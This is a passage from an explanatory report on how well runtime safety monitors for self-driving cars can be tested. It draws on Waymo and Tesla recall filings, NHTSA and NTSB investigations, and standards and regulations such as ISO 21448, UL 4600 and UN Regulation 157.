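Choosing the threshold on the test data can make any result meaningless. A researcher with 299 failures could set the threshold just below their lowest score, and the monitor would catch all 299. The guarantee of 99% recall would not apply, because the test could not have produced a miss. In practice, fixing thresholds beforehand put a simpler monitor ahead of SRP on one planner.

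Failures that the monitor shares with the driving model are harder to notice. The chance that nobody catches an error is

P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model fails)

If a model fails once in a million moments and its monitor misses 10% of those failures, one moment in ten million goes wrong without an alarm. But if the model and monitor learned from the same data, the monitor might miss 90% of the failures, and the rate of undetected failures would be about one in 1.1 million. The monitor would then be almost useless, even if it had caught 90% of the faults in a test built from other kinds of error.

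Cars in one fleet also share failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which Waymo cars entered motorway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when the cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between cones. A monitor that missed one of those seven would quite possibly have missed them all, so for testing a monitor the 13 occasions are closer to three failures than to 13.

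### What operators publish about their own checks

Waymo's safety report describes several backups for its driving software, including a second computer, duplicate braking and steering, and a separate collision-avoidance system that can slow or stop the car if the main software misses an object. According to the report, the car also runs thousands of checks on its systems every second. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the company's networks produce signals for validating planned paths. These descriptions give no recall, false positive rate or lead time, so they don't show how well the checks work.

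Recall filings are sometimes more informative, because they describe a check in a case where something went wrong. The flood filing shows that Waymo's cars check for water they may not be able to cross. The construction-zone filing describes a software update that slows cars when they detect that they may be in such a zone and gives remote staff more ways to help. Neither filing gives error rates, and in both, Waymo left blank the field for any warning that can occur before the defect.

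Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras and has a different kind of monitor, a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. Most of what the public knows about the monitor's failures comes from a federal investigation.

### Could anyone test a monitor on the official cases?

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, among about 2.4 million Teslas. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and the check on the cameras both relied on those same cameras, so they may have failed for the same reason.

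Tesla has worked on an update to the monitor, and estimated that it might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is Tesla's own judgement, and it doesn't mean the update would have prevented those crashes. Even if the estimate were treated as a test result, three out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting, in which case the number of failures the monitor missed is unknown.

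The agency has since requested much of the information a proper test would need. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. For each crash, the agency also requests the number of visibility alerts during the drive, the time from the last alert to the impact, the video and the planned path. With these records, an outside engineer could measure lead times and run an image-based detector on the same scenes. Measuring false alarms would require the same data from uneventful drives. Producing an attribution map would also require the version of the driving network that the car was running.

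The school bus cases raise a different problem, because the cars had often detected the bus. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's December 2025 filing to NHTSA, a software release that August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Some cars waiting for a bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. As with the pedestrian in Tempe, an attribution map could have highlighted the bus and looked normal. A simple rule against moving while the stop arm is out would have caught the error.

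Waymo's field monitoring found the first of these events on 22 September 2025, and the company finished installing a fix on 17 November. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. This car stopped first. Its software registered uncertainty and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt, and the cause is still under investigation.

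This is an unusually good record for testing a monitor, even though it covers one event. It includes outside video, the question the software sent, the human's answer and what the car did next. It shows that an alarm occurred and came in time. It cannot show how many similar questions assistants answered correctly, which is needed to judge whether asking for help usually works. NHTSA's newer review, which Reuters reported in November, is meant to examine why the violations continued.

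The public filing on the motorway construction zones gives dates, places and a brief cause. Waymo said its cars entered the zones because they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A monitor that flags unusual images might help with the unrecognised zones, while checking the planned path against the cones could catch both kinds of error if the perception software had detected the cones. Because the place and time of each mistake are known, Waymo could test these ideas by replaying its logs, but outsiders don't have those logs.

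Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June after updating the software, but the problem returned. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports a new recall in November after 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles rather than 4,488, but that figure matches the June recall and may have been copied from it. California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways days before the new recall. A test of the June update would need to establish whether each car had detected that it might be in a construction zone, because a missed detection and a weak response need different repairs.

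### What standards and laws ask for

The main engineering standards call for monitoring without specifying how accurate it must be. Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard published in 2022, manufacturers should reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios and watch for new ones after cars go on sale. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification that isn't yet a full standard, extends this to AI and includes measures to take during operation. Aslam and colleagues argue that standards such as ISO 21448 depend on detailed requirements, and that engineers cannot write these for a network that recognises pedestrians from pixels.

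UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal if a claim in the argument were false. A claim that "the monitor catches 99% of failures" would need evidence like the calculation above. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

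US federal law does not require companies to get driving software approved before they use it, or to install any particular monitor. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Waymo, for example, told the agency about the Santa Monica collision the day it happened and filed the required report five days later.

European rules require more before a car reaches the road. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. These systems must detect their own failures and the limits of their operating conditions, and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Most monitors that researchers have tested could not give that much warning. The regulation also requires a recorder that stores the times of handover requests and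 emergency manoeuvres, which would help investigators measure lead time. For fully driverless vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires failure detection, a manoeuvre to stop the car safely, and reports on safety in service.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving was not yet in force in late 2026. A working party endorsed the draft in January and sent it for a vote scheduled for June. On the UN's usual timetable, it could take effect in early 2027 at the earliest. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and provides for continuing checks and independent incident investigations. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

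None of these standards or laws appears to require attribution maps or any other explanation of a network's individual driving decisions. ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property that can support a safety argument, and a developer could offer attribution maps as evidence under UL 4600. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it largely leaves vehicles to separate legislation. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes future rules for automated vehicles, so those rules could still include a duty to explain decisions.
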